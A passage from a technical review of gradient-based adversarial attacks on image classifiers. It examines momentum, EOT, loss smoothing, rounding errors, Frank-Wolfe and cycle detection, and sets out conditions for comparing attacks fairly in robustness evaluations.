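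$$\frac{n}{N}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

The noise term is the same however the attacker splits the budget between steps and draws per step. The other term is 1/200 with one draw per step and 1/10 with 20 draws per step, which favours taking more steps with fewer draws each.

This applies to steps along raw gradients, whose errors cancel as the steps add up. Sign steps need some averaging before the attack takes the sign. In the earlier example, a pixel has a true slope of 1 and noise of standard deviation 3. We assume here that a run with no wrong moves would carry it 2ε, the full width of its range.

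| Use of 200 gradients | Step size | Correct sign | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, 20 draws each | ε/5 | 93% | 1.7ε |
| 200 steps, one draw each | ε/100 | 63% | 0.5ε |
| 200 steps, one draw each, moving average with μ = 0.9 | ε/100 | 93% once settled | 1.7ε |

Momentum matches EOT here for the same number of gradients. The calculation assumes independent errors, which is doubtful for a deterministic model but reasonable for a defence that draws new random values on every call. Old gradients do little harm when the steps are this small, because they are nine steps old on average, and nine steps move a pixel by at most 0.09ε.

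EOT is better if the gradient changes within a few steps or if the run is too short to accumulate enough past gradients. It is also faster on hardware that can process 20 draws in parallel, since steps have to run one after another. Some loss functions, such as one computed from the average class scores, need several draws at the same point.

### Momentum against random transformations

Sitawarin and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for momentum in a white-box attack. They built a defence from 33 kinds of transformation and tuned it to be as robust as possible. They then attacked it on Imagenette with a budget of 16/255 and ten draws per step. Its accuracy without an attack was 89%.

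They changed the standard EOT attack in two ways. First, they replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss on the average class scores and gave less weight to gradients from certain branches of the network. Second, they added AggMo, a form of momentum that averages several running sums with different decay factors. The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent.

| Loss and gradient | No momentum | AggMo |
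|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70 | 23 |
| Margin loss, reweighted branches | 51 | 6 |

Momentum lowered accuracy by about 45 points in both rows, even though every step already averaged ten draws. On deterministic, adversarially trained models, it typically lowers accuracy by a fraction of a point.

Some of this gain may come from longer steps. The published algorithm takes the sign of each gradient, adds it to the running sums, and moves the image by the average of those sums without taking the sign again. At μ = 0.9, a running sum of identical signs grows to ten times the size of one sign, so a pixel with a steady direction changes much more per step than it would without momentum. The researchers tried several step-size schedules while choosing their optimiser, but the final comparison used default settings for every optimiser except AggMo, so a plain attack with longer steps might have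 closed part of the gap.

The form of momentum also mattered. With a single running sum, results depended heavily on the decay factor, whose best value changed with the dataset and transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues tried several techniques from transfer attacks, and adding the momentum of Dong and colleagues made the attack weaker. On CIFAR-10, their complete attack lowered accuracy only from 33.8% to 29.9%, so the large gain on Imagenette may be unusual.

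They attribute the attack's success to less variable gradients. Among the losses they compared, the strongest attacks had the lowest gradient variance, and two measures that ignore the gradient's size showed the same pattern. Momentum helped in their experiment, and it plausibly did so by reducing noise, but they didn't test this by comparing how much the step direction varied with and without momentum.

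Even with averaging, the attack took a lot of computation. Accuracy levelled off only after more than a thousand steps, and each step used ten draws, so each image required over 10,000 gradient evaluations.

AutoAttack combined with EOT was weaker than the standard EOT attack against the same defence, leaving 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette compared with 70.8%. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image after one misclassification, which may have happened by chance. Auto-PGD's step-size rule is probably less reliable too, because it checks whether the loss has risen, and here the loss also changes at random.

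Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, found the same reversal on CIFAR-10 classifiers that add noise inside the network. All 11 noisy models kept higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under a 20-step PGD attack, in one case 41.4% against 24.0%. On the three models without noise, AutoAttack was the stronger attack, as it normally is. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a randomised defence works.

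### Rough losses and smoothing

Computing 20 gradients at the same point doesn't help against a deterministic model, because all 20 are identical. The k-winners-take-all defence (k-WTA) is deterministic but makes the loss surface very rough by keeping only the k largest activations in each layer and setting the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept, making the loss jump. The gradient measures only the slope between jumps, so it doesn't predict the next jump.

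*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) attacks such defences with the Weierstrass transform, another name for the Gaussian smoothing of the loss described earlier. The attack, WT-PGD, is PGD with the gradient averaged over 16 noisy copies of the image at each step. Wu and colleagues had already used this kind of averaging to improve transfer.

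The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for k-WTA and Anti-Adversaries, with the number of gradient evaluations per image in brackets. Anti-Adversaries is a defence that adds a layer in front of a trained network and also makes the loss discontinuous.

| Defence and dataset | PGD, 10 steps (10) | PGD, 100 steps (100) | WT-PGD, 10 steps (160) | WT-PGD, 100 steps (1,600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
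| k-WTA, CIFAR-10 | 58.0 | 48.2 | 33.1 | 30.7 |
| k-WTA, CIFAR-100 | 44.3 | 37.5 | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| k-WTA, Imagenette | 55.7 | 52.0 | 33.6 | 28.3 |
| Anti-Adversaries, CIFAR-10 | 63.2 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 25.9 |
| Anti-Adversaries, CIFAR-100 | 47.9 | 43.6 | 29.6 | 21.2 |
| Anti-Adversaries, Imagenette | 69.3 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 39.4 |

Eustratiadis and colleagues compare attacks with equal numbers of steps, which favours smoothing because each smoothed step needs 16 times as many evaluations as a plain one. Comparing ten smoothed steps with 100 plain ones is fairer, though the smoothed attack still uses 60% more evaluations. In that comparison, smoothing lowers the accuracy of k-WTA by 13 to 18 points more than the plain attack does, but its advantage against Anti-Adversaries on CIFAR-10 disappears.

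Past gradients seem to be a poor substitute for gradients at nearby points here. On the CIFAR-10 k-WTA model, an attack with Nesterov momentum and rescaled copies of the image left 55.3% accuracy, only slightly less than ten steps of PGD did. VMI-FGSM, which combines momentum with nearby samples, left 46.9%. Smoothing reduced these figures to 43.0% and 38.9%, but plain PGD with smoothing lowered accuracy further than either. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of momentum, since both attacks were designed for transfer and differ from PGD in other ways. DSNGD, which spreads its noisy samples over the steps, would need a sixteenth of the gradients per step, but Schwinn and colleagues did not test it on k-WTA.

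The average gradient equals the slope of the smoothed loss if the loss has only kinks, as in ordinary networks, but not if it has jumps, as with k-WTA. Suppose the loss along one pixel is 1 − z when z is negative and 3 + 3z when it is positive, so it jumps from 1 to 3 at zero. At z = −0.1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the smoothed loss has a slope of about 4.5. It rises because of the jump, which none of the sampled gradients includes. Their average is −0.4, so the attack would move the pixel away from the higher loss. WT-PGD evidently works on k-WTA anyway, presumably because the slopes between the jumps still follow the wider trend.

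Some randomised defences also have rough losses, and for these Eustratiadis and colleagues combine smoothing with EOT. They tested this on SE-SNN, which adds random noise near the network's output. Ten steps of plain PGD left 46.6% accuracy. EOT alone, with 16 draws of the defence's noise at one point, reduced this to 39.5%, and smoothing alone, with one draw at each of 16 noisy copies of the input, reduced it to 39.7%. Using both, with 16 draws at each of 16 copies, reduced it to 21.3%.

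They conclude that the two methods complement each other, but the combination used 256 gradients per step and each method alone used 16. In a further test, neither method matched the combination even with 32 samples, which is still far fewer than 256. With m noisy copies and n draws at each, the variance of the average gradient is

$$\frac{V_{\text{position}}}{m}+\frac{V_{\text{draw}}}{mn},$$

where the two numerators measure how much the gradient varies between positions and between draws at one position. For a fixed total mn, this is smallest at n = 1. One draw at each of 256 copies should therefore work at least as well as the combination, and it would have been the natural comparison.

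### Vanishing gradients and rounding errors

A small gradient doesn't harm a sign attack in itself, because the sign of 10⁻³⁰ is the same as the sign of 1. The trouble starts when the computer can't represent the gradient accurately. Write $z_i$ for the score of class i and $p_i$ for its probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

$$\nabla_x L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

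The first term pushes the correct class's score down, and the sum pushes the other scores up. If the correct class's score exceeds every other score by well over 17, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1. The first term then becomes zero but the sum does not, so the gradient has the wrong direction. If the lead is more than about 100, the other probabilities also round to zero, and so the whole gradient is zero.

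Momentum can move an image across a flat region of the loss only if earlier steps outside that region produced useful gradients. It can't correct a rounding error that distorts every gradient in the same way.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes rescaling the scores before computing the loss. The attack multiplies every score by t/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two highest scores, so the gap becomes t. It treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. For a two-class model with a gap of 20, setting t = 1 raises the factor in front of the useful gradient from about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.013.

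An earlier version of this loss always used t = 1. Yu and colleagues instead choose t at each step to minimise an upper bound on the relative rounding error. With two classes, the best t is about 1.28, which makes the gradient less than 4% larger than t = 1 does. The practical benefit was also small, with a median of 0.03 points of robust accuracy on their 15 CIFAR-10 models under an L∞ budget.

Rescaling can make a large difference. On a defence called neural level sets, attacking with cross-entropy left the classifier with 79.12% accuracy, while attacking with the new loss left it with 40.12%. Both attacks used 100 steps, the same shrinking step size and the same momentum, so momentum hadn't compensated for the bad gradients. An ordinary margin loss, which involves no probabilities, did just as well as the new loss, leaving 40.07%.

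Across the 15 models, the median gain over cross-entropy was 2.2 points, and on 14 of them the new loss came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack. Rounding may not explain these smaller gains, because rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, which could help even in exact arithmetic. Running the cross-entropy attack with 64-bit numbers would help separate the two effects.

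### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Singelée and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026) that training a classifier with reinforcement learning can also hinder iterative attacks. During training, the classifier guesses a class at random according to its probabilities, or sometimes uniformly, and receives a reward if the guess is correct. The finished model is deterministic, so EOT would not help an attacker.

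They compared this method with ordinary supervised training on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74 | 88.50 |
| PGD, L2 budget of 7 | 5.00 | 55.77 |
| PGD, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 13.35 | 15.76 |
| PGD, L∞ budget of 16/255 | 0.29 | 4.18 |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.42 | 16.71 |
| Examples made on the supervised model | 5.81 | 8.29 |

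The 55.77% reflects a failed attack and can't be the model's true robust accuracy. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 16/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 3.5, half the L2 budget of 7. Every adversarial example from the L∞ attack at 16/255 is therefore also within the L2 budget, so the model's true robust accuracy under that budget is at most 4.18%.

Zou and colleagues recognise that reinforcement learning hides adversarial examples without removing them. They attribute Auto-PGD's success to its adaptive search, but sign steps may explain it instead. The paper also gives a budget of 7 for AutoAttack, but its Auto-PGD results are within 2.3 points of its results for PGD at 8/255 for all four CIFAR-10 training methods. The Auto-PGD runs therefore probably used the L∞ budget, and if so, plain sign steps did about as well as Auto-PGD.

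The study also measured the similarity between successive gradients during an attack. It was about 0.8 for the supervised model and −0.2 for the other, whose successive gradients often pointed in partly opposite directions. Repeated overshooting would also produce negative similarity, in which case smaller steps or momentum might help. The researchers tested momentum only as part of Auto-PGD and left attacks designed for these models to future work.

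Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave more convincing results. On CIFAR-10, the combined model kept 32.4% accuracy against Square Attack, compared with 19.6% for supervised adversarial training. Square Attack uses no gradients, so hidden gradients can't directly explain that lead. On CIFAR-100, the lead shrank to 1.2 points, and the supervised model was slightly more robust under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

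## Counting the cost and comparing attacks fairly

Researchers often call a new attack more efficient than PGD, which can mean that it needs fewer gradient evaluations to first fool an image, fools more images with the same number of evaluations, or takes less time to run. On undefended models, where success rates are already near 100%, momentum has little room to increase the number of images fooled, but it can still reduce the number of evaluations needed to fool each one.

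### Three meanings of "more efficient"

Suppose two attacks run on the same 100 images, with a limit of 100 gradients per image. Each attack stops working on an image as soon as it fools the classifier. Attack A succeeds on 40 images after four gradients each and never succeeds on the rest. Attack B succeeds on 30 images after eight gradients each and on another 20 after 50 gradients each. Attack A does more bookkeeping, so each of its gradients takes 20 milliseconds, compared with 10 for attack B.

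| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradients per fooled image | 4 | 24.8 | A |
| Images fooled within 10 gradients | 40 | 30 | A |
| Images fooled within 100 gradients | 40 | 50 | B |
| Gradients for the whole test | 6,160 | 6,240 | A, barely |
| Running time for the whole test | 123 seconds | 62 seconds | B |

Attack B averages more gradients per success partly because it succeeds on 20 hard images where attack A always fails. Without them, its average would be 8. The number of gradients per success is therefore a fair measure only if both attacks succeed on the same images. It also has little effect on the total number of gradients when an attack fails on many images, since attack A uses 97% of its gradients on images where it never succeeds.

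Running time also depends on the software. Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard PGD code in three popular attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) doesn't check for success during a run. If an image fools the classifier after three steps, the attack still runs all its steps, so an attack that succeeds sooner saves no time unless the user adds a check.

Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* that a PGD test with 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once, because every step needs a forward and a backward pass.

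### Fewer gradients with the Frank-Wolfe attack

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, counted how many gradients an attack computes before it first succeeds. Their attack adapts a method for constrained optimisation that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. At each step, it finds the allowed image that would be best if the loss were linear, and moves a fraction γ of the way towards it. Any point on the line between two allowed images is also allowed, so the attack doesn't need to project back onto the budget as PGD does.

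Under the L∞ norm, the best image on a plane is a corner of the allowed set, where every pixel has changed by the full ε. The attack chooses the corner from a moving average of gradients. With δ for the perturbation, and the sign of the gradients $g_t$ chosen so that the attack climbs, each step is

$$m_t=\mu\,m_{t-1}+(1-\mu)\,g_t,\qquad \delta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\delta_t+\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(m_t).$$

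A single step with γ = 1 is FGSM. In a longer run, the factor 1 − γ shrinks the existing perturbation before the attack adds the new move. Starting from the clean image, the perturbation after T steps is

$$\delta_T=\varepsilon\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma(1-\gamma)^{T-1-k}\operatorname{sign}(m_k).$$

The attack therefore averages gradients to choose a direction, then sets each pixel's position to a weighted average of the directions chosen so far. At γ = 0.5, a pixel that always moves up reaches 0.5ε, 0.75ε and 0.875ε in its first three steps. If its direction then reverses, the next step takes it to −0.06ε, whereas a PGD pixel at the edge of the budget with a step size of ε/3 would only move back to 0.67ε.

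Chen and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an undefended MNIST network, using 1,000 images and ε = 0.3, and on Inception v3, using 250 ImageNet images and ε = 0.05. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1 in both tests. PGD, MI-FGSM and Frank-Wolfe all succeeded on every image, so the comparison is only about speed. One-step FGSM succeeded on only 21.5% of the MNIST images and 1.2% of the ImageNet images.

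| Attack | Gradients per success, MNIST | Gradients per success, ImageNet | Largest pixel change, MNIST | Largest pixel change, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 8.7 | 0.277 | 0.049 |
| MI-FGSM | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.279 | 0.049 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 3.3 | 4.8 | 0.256 | 0.019 |

Comparing PGD with MI-FGSM nearly isolates the effect of momentum. The researchers tuned the step size of each attack separately and chose the same values for both, 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on ImageNet. Unless the starting points differed, momentum alone reduced the number of gradients by 35% on MNIST and 43% on ImageNet.

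Frank-Wolfe saved a further 0.7 gradients on MNIST and 0.2 on ImageNet. It also used momentum, with the same decay factor of 0.9 as MI-FGSM. Chen and colleagues did not report a run without momentum, so their results don't show how fast the projection-free step would be on its own.

The researchers attribute the smaller perturbations to the absence of projection, but the step size could explain most of the difference on ImageNet. Frank-Wolfe used γ = 0.1 there, so its first step changed each pixel by 0.005. A pixel that moves in one direction for 4.8 such steps, each a little shorter than the last, ends about 0.020 from its original value, close to the reported 0.019. PGD's tuned step of 0.03 moves a pixel further than that in a single step, and the smallest step they tried for PGD was 0.01.

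In the version published in 2020, Chen and colleagues added a test on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and the speed advantage disappeared. The success rates were 24.0% for PGD, 24.1% for MI-FGSM and 24.3% for Frank-Wolfe, and the attacks used an average of 15.6, 15.8 and 15.8 gradients respectively. These averages may include the failed attacks. If every failed run used 20 gradients, the failures alone would contribute about 15 to each average, making it a poor measure of how quickly the successful runs finished.

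The 2020 version also gives a convergence guarantee. It concerns the Frank-Wolfe gap, the rise in loss that a flat plane would predict for the best allowed move. The gap is zero only where no small allowed move raises the loss at a significant rate. After T steps, the smallest gap so far is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\,K\,D^2\,H}{T}},\qquad C=\frac{1+\mu}{1-\mu},$$

where D is the largest distance between two allowed images, H is the gap in loss between the clean image and the best allowed one, and K limits how quickly the gradient can change. The theorem doesn't require a concave loss, unlike the one for AdaMI. It does require a gradient without sudden changes, which networks with kinks don't have, although Chen and colleagues cite evidence that batch normalisation makes loss surfaces smoother.

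Momentum makes this guarantee worse. At μ = 0.9, C is 19, so reaching the same bound takes 19 times as many steps as it would without momentum. An upper bound can be very loose, so this doesn't contradict the experiments, but the theory gives no reason to expect momentum to speed up the attack.

### What else the same gradients can buy

An evaluator with a fixed number of gradients can use them to find better starting points. In the DSNGD experiments, two steps of output-diversified initialisation helped PGD about as much as a whole sampled history of gradients did, but only on some models.

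Changing the loss function costs even less, since the attack still computes one gradient per step. Xie and colleagues use the probability margin, which is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class:

$$L_{pm}=p_{max}-p_y,\qquad \nabla L_{pm}=p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y)+p_{max}\,\nabla\log p_{max}.$$

The gradient is a weighted sum of two others. The first, from cross-entropy, raises all the wrong classes. The second raises the leading wrong class and lowers all the others. The first dominates while the model is confident in the correct class. Near the decision boundary, the correct class and the leading wrong class have nearly equal probabilities, so both gradients have about the same weight and the attack focuses more on the leading wrong class.

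The comparison covers several losses and attack methods, each run for 100 steps on the same 29 defended models. The table gives the percentage-point reduction in robust accuracy relative to plain PGD with cross-entropy, calculated from the published results.

| Change to plain PGD with cross-entropy | Median | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum and automatic step size (Auto-PGD) | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.41 |
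| Probability margin loss | 2.21 | 1.18 | 8.35 |
| Alternating between loss functions | 2.76 | 1.79 | 8.26 |
| Probability margin attack | 2.93 | 1.89 | 8.90 |

The smallest gain from a new loss is almost three times the largest gain from Auto-PGD. The choice of loss also affects how much Auto-PGD helps, since its median advantage over PGD falls to 0.06 points when both attacks use the probability margin. Testing only with cross-entropy may therefore overstate how much momentum helps an evaluator who already uses a better loss.

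The probability margin attack in the last row has two stages. The first raises the leading wrong class on one restart and lowers the correct one on the next, and the second uses the full loss. Within each stage, the step size shrinks smoothly from 2ε towards zero. Compared with plain PGD using the same loss, this schedule and the extra stage lowered robust accuracy by a median of 0.73 points. The attack uses no momentum, so a simple schedule of shrinking steps may also provide some of the benefit that authors attribute to averaging.

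Adding a different kind of attack usually lowers measured robust accuracy more than repeating a similar one. On ten CIFAR-10 models, following the probability margin attack with PGD on cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.03 points. Following it with Auto-PGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn lowered robust accuracy by 0.05 to 0.50 points, though this used nine times as many steps. A version of this second pair of attacks gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in about a quarter of the time.

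Hou and colleagues instead reduce the computation in each step. They observed that the values inside a network change less and less between successive PGD steps, so much of each forward pass repeats earlier work. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, these changes became small after a few steps, especially if the network was adversarially trained.

Their attack, Spiking-PGD, stores each layer's output. If the input to a layer has changed by less than a chosen proportion since the previous step, the attack reuses the stored result. A linear layer A makes the logic easy to see, because its output can be written as

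$$A(a_t)=A(a_{t-1})+A(a_t-a_{t-1}).$$

When the input changes only slightly, the second term is small, and the attack omits it. But a stored result is not connected to the current image, so the ordinary backward pass would return no gradient through it. Hou and colleagues supply a substitute gradient.

The Spiking-PGD paper proves that the best choice of which layers to recompute is at least as good as stopping the attack early, because stopping early is one of the available choices. The proof doesn't show that the method's threshold finds the best choice, so the evidence that the method works well is experimental. The paper reports that adversarial training with Spiking-PGD performed comparably to standard adversarial training while using 30% of the computing budget.

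Spiking-PGD and momentum both reuse information from earlier steps. Spiking-PGD reuses layer outputs, which works best when consecutive steps are nearly identical, whereas momentum averages gradients, which reduces noise most when the steps differ.

### Stopping when PGD enters a cycle

Plain PGD with a fixed step size computes each image from the previous one alone, so a run that returns to an earlier image will repeat the same cycle of images. None of those images fooled the model, so no further step can succeed, and Doldo and colleagues could safely stop the run.

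With momentum, the next step also depends on the accumulated gradients. Suppose a pixel starts at 0, where the slope is 1, and the slope one step higher is −3. Plain PGD moves the pixel up, then back down, and repeats this forever. An attack that follows the sign of a running sum with μ = 1 also moves up first, because its sum is 1. The sum then becomes −2 and the pixel returns to 0. There the slope of 1 raises the sum only to −1, so the pixel moves down again, to a position it has not visited before.

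A momentum attack is provably in a cycle only if both the image and its accumulated gradients match those of an earlier step. With a fixed step size, the image can take only a limited number of positions, but the accumulated gradients can take far more values, so a match of both is much less likely than a match of the image alone. For Auto-PGD, the previous move, step size and progress towards the next checkpoint must also match. DSNGD draws new noise at every step, so repetition can't prove that it is stuck.

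Stopping early leaves steps for more attempts. On one CIFAR-100 model, when PGD failed to fool the model on an image, it started repeating itself after an average of 37 steps. A budget of 1,000 steps could therefore cover about 27 such runs. Comparing a momentum attack with a PGD run that repeats itself for most of its steps overstates the benefit of momentum, because PGD could have used those steps to restart.

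Restarting PGD helped only slightly. Doldo and colleagues allowed PGD 500 steps per image and made it jump to a random starting point whenever it entered a cycle. On seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with stopping at the first cycle. On the model with the largest drop, the number of steps taken on images for which PGD never fooled the model rose from about 176,000 to 2.4 million.

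Timings of cycle detection show that running time doesn't always fall in proportion to the number of gradients computed. On one CIFAR-10 model, cycle detection reduced the number of steps by 46% but the time by only 35%. On a CIFAR-100 model where the attack rarely repeated a perturbation, it reduced steps by 1.7% and increased the time by 1.9%. The extra work comes from checking each perturbation against a list of short numerical fingerprints of the earlier ones.

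In the same study, Auto-PGD left robust accuracy 7 to 11 points higher than PGD did on four of the seven models, even though Auto-PGD used five restarts and PGD used one run. In the two independent comparisons described earlier, Auto-PGD was never more than 0.1 points weaker than PGD on defended models. An error in the setup therefore seems more likely than a real weakness in Auto-PGD. Researchers can often catch such errors by first reproducing a published result for the rival attack on the same model.

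### Steadier directions as evidence

Momentum makes successive steps more alike, and researchers have used this as evidence that it improves an attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a study from August 2026, gives a reason for caution. It compares three small Fashion-MNIST networks, one trained normally and two trained adversarially at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The researcher ran 20 steps of PGD from a random start on 3,000 correctly classified images per network and measured the cosine similarity of successive gradients.

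At the start of the attack, the average similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the network trained at 0.2. This difference is a poor guide to how well the attack worked, because the two networks had similar robust accuracy, 73.0% and 75.3%, at the attack budget of 0.1 used for these measurements. PGD also fooled the ordinarily trained network on every test image, although successive gradients on that network were only moderately similar at first and became less similar as the attack went on.

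The results at a budget of 0.1 are the better evidence, and they show that very different gradient patterns can lead to nearly the same success rate. The study emphasises a larger contrast at a budget of 0.2, where the network with the steadier gradients kept 8.4% accuracy and the other kept 68.2%. However, the gradients in that comparison were measured at a different budget from the accuracy.

Loss curves were no more informative. The two adversarially trained networks also had similar average final losses, 0.388 and 0.440, despite their very different accuracy at the larger budget. The step at which each image was first misclassified distinguished the networks more clearly, but that measure already includes whether the attack succeeded.

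The study compares different networks under one attack, so it doesn't test whether steadier directions help on a given network. It also covers only one small architecture and one dataset. Even so, anyone who presents steadier directions as evidence for a stronger attack needs to show that they made the attack succeed more often.

### Conditions of a fair test

A fair comparison gives both attacks the same number of gradients per image. The count has to include gradients used for noisy samples, restarts and finding a starting point. The comparison should also cover several limits, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 gradients, because the better attack may change as the limit rises. Running time belongs in a separate column, measured on the same hardware with the same rule for stopping after a success.

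The baseline needs a search for a good step size, using images that don't appear in the final test. The search should include steps as large as 2ε, which worked best for plain PGD on some models. Momentum needs a separate search because it changes how far pixels move. Using the same step size for both attacks can favour either one. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, for example, momentum looked far more useful at 2ε than at ε/4.

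Both attacks should maximise the same loss and start from the same points. If those points are random, the researcher can save and reuse them. PGD should also restart when it enters a cycle, so that it doesn't waste its budget.

When two attacks are run on the same images, comparing their results image by image is more precise than comparing two separate accuracy figures. Let a be the number of images that only the first attack fools and b the number that only the second fools. If the attacks were equally strong, b − a would typically be around $\sqrt{a+b}$ in size. A gain of 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 images is a difference of 30 images. If b is 40 and a is 10, the difference is more than four times the typical size. If b is 240 and a is 210, it is only 1.4 times the typical size, and a different set of test images could easily reverse it.

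The test should cover several models, including defended ones on which plain PGD misses adversarial examples that another attack can find. Results for each model matter as much as the average, because the gain on one model with misleading gradients can be many times larger than on the others. The median is less sensitive to such a model than the mean.

Finally, the researcher has to switch momentum on and off while leaving everything else unchanged. For an attack that also adapts its step size, this takes four versions:

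| | Fixed step size | Adaptive step size |
|---|---|---|
| No momentum | Plain PGD | Step control alone |
| Momentum | Momentum alone | Full attack |

Comparing the two rows shows the effect of momentum under each kind of step control. If momentum helps with a fixed step size but not with an adaptive one, its main benefit was probably to compensate for steps that were too long. The missing test for Auto-PGD is step control without momentum. The equivalent test for DSNGD would keep the random noise but follow only the newest gradient. For ACG, it would keep the automatic step size and set the weight on the previous direction to zero.
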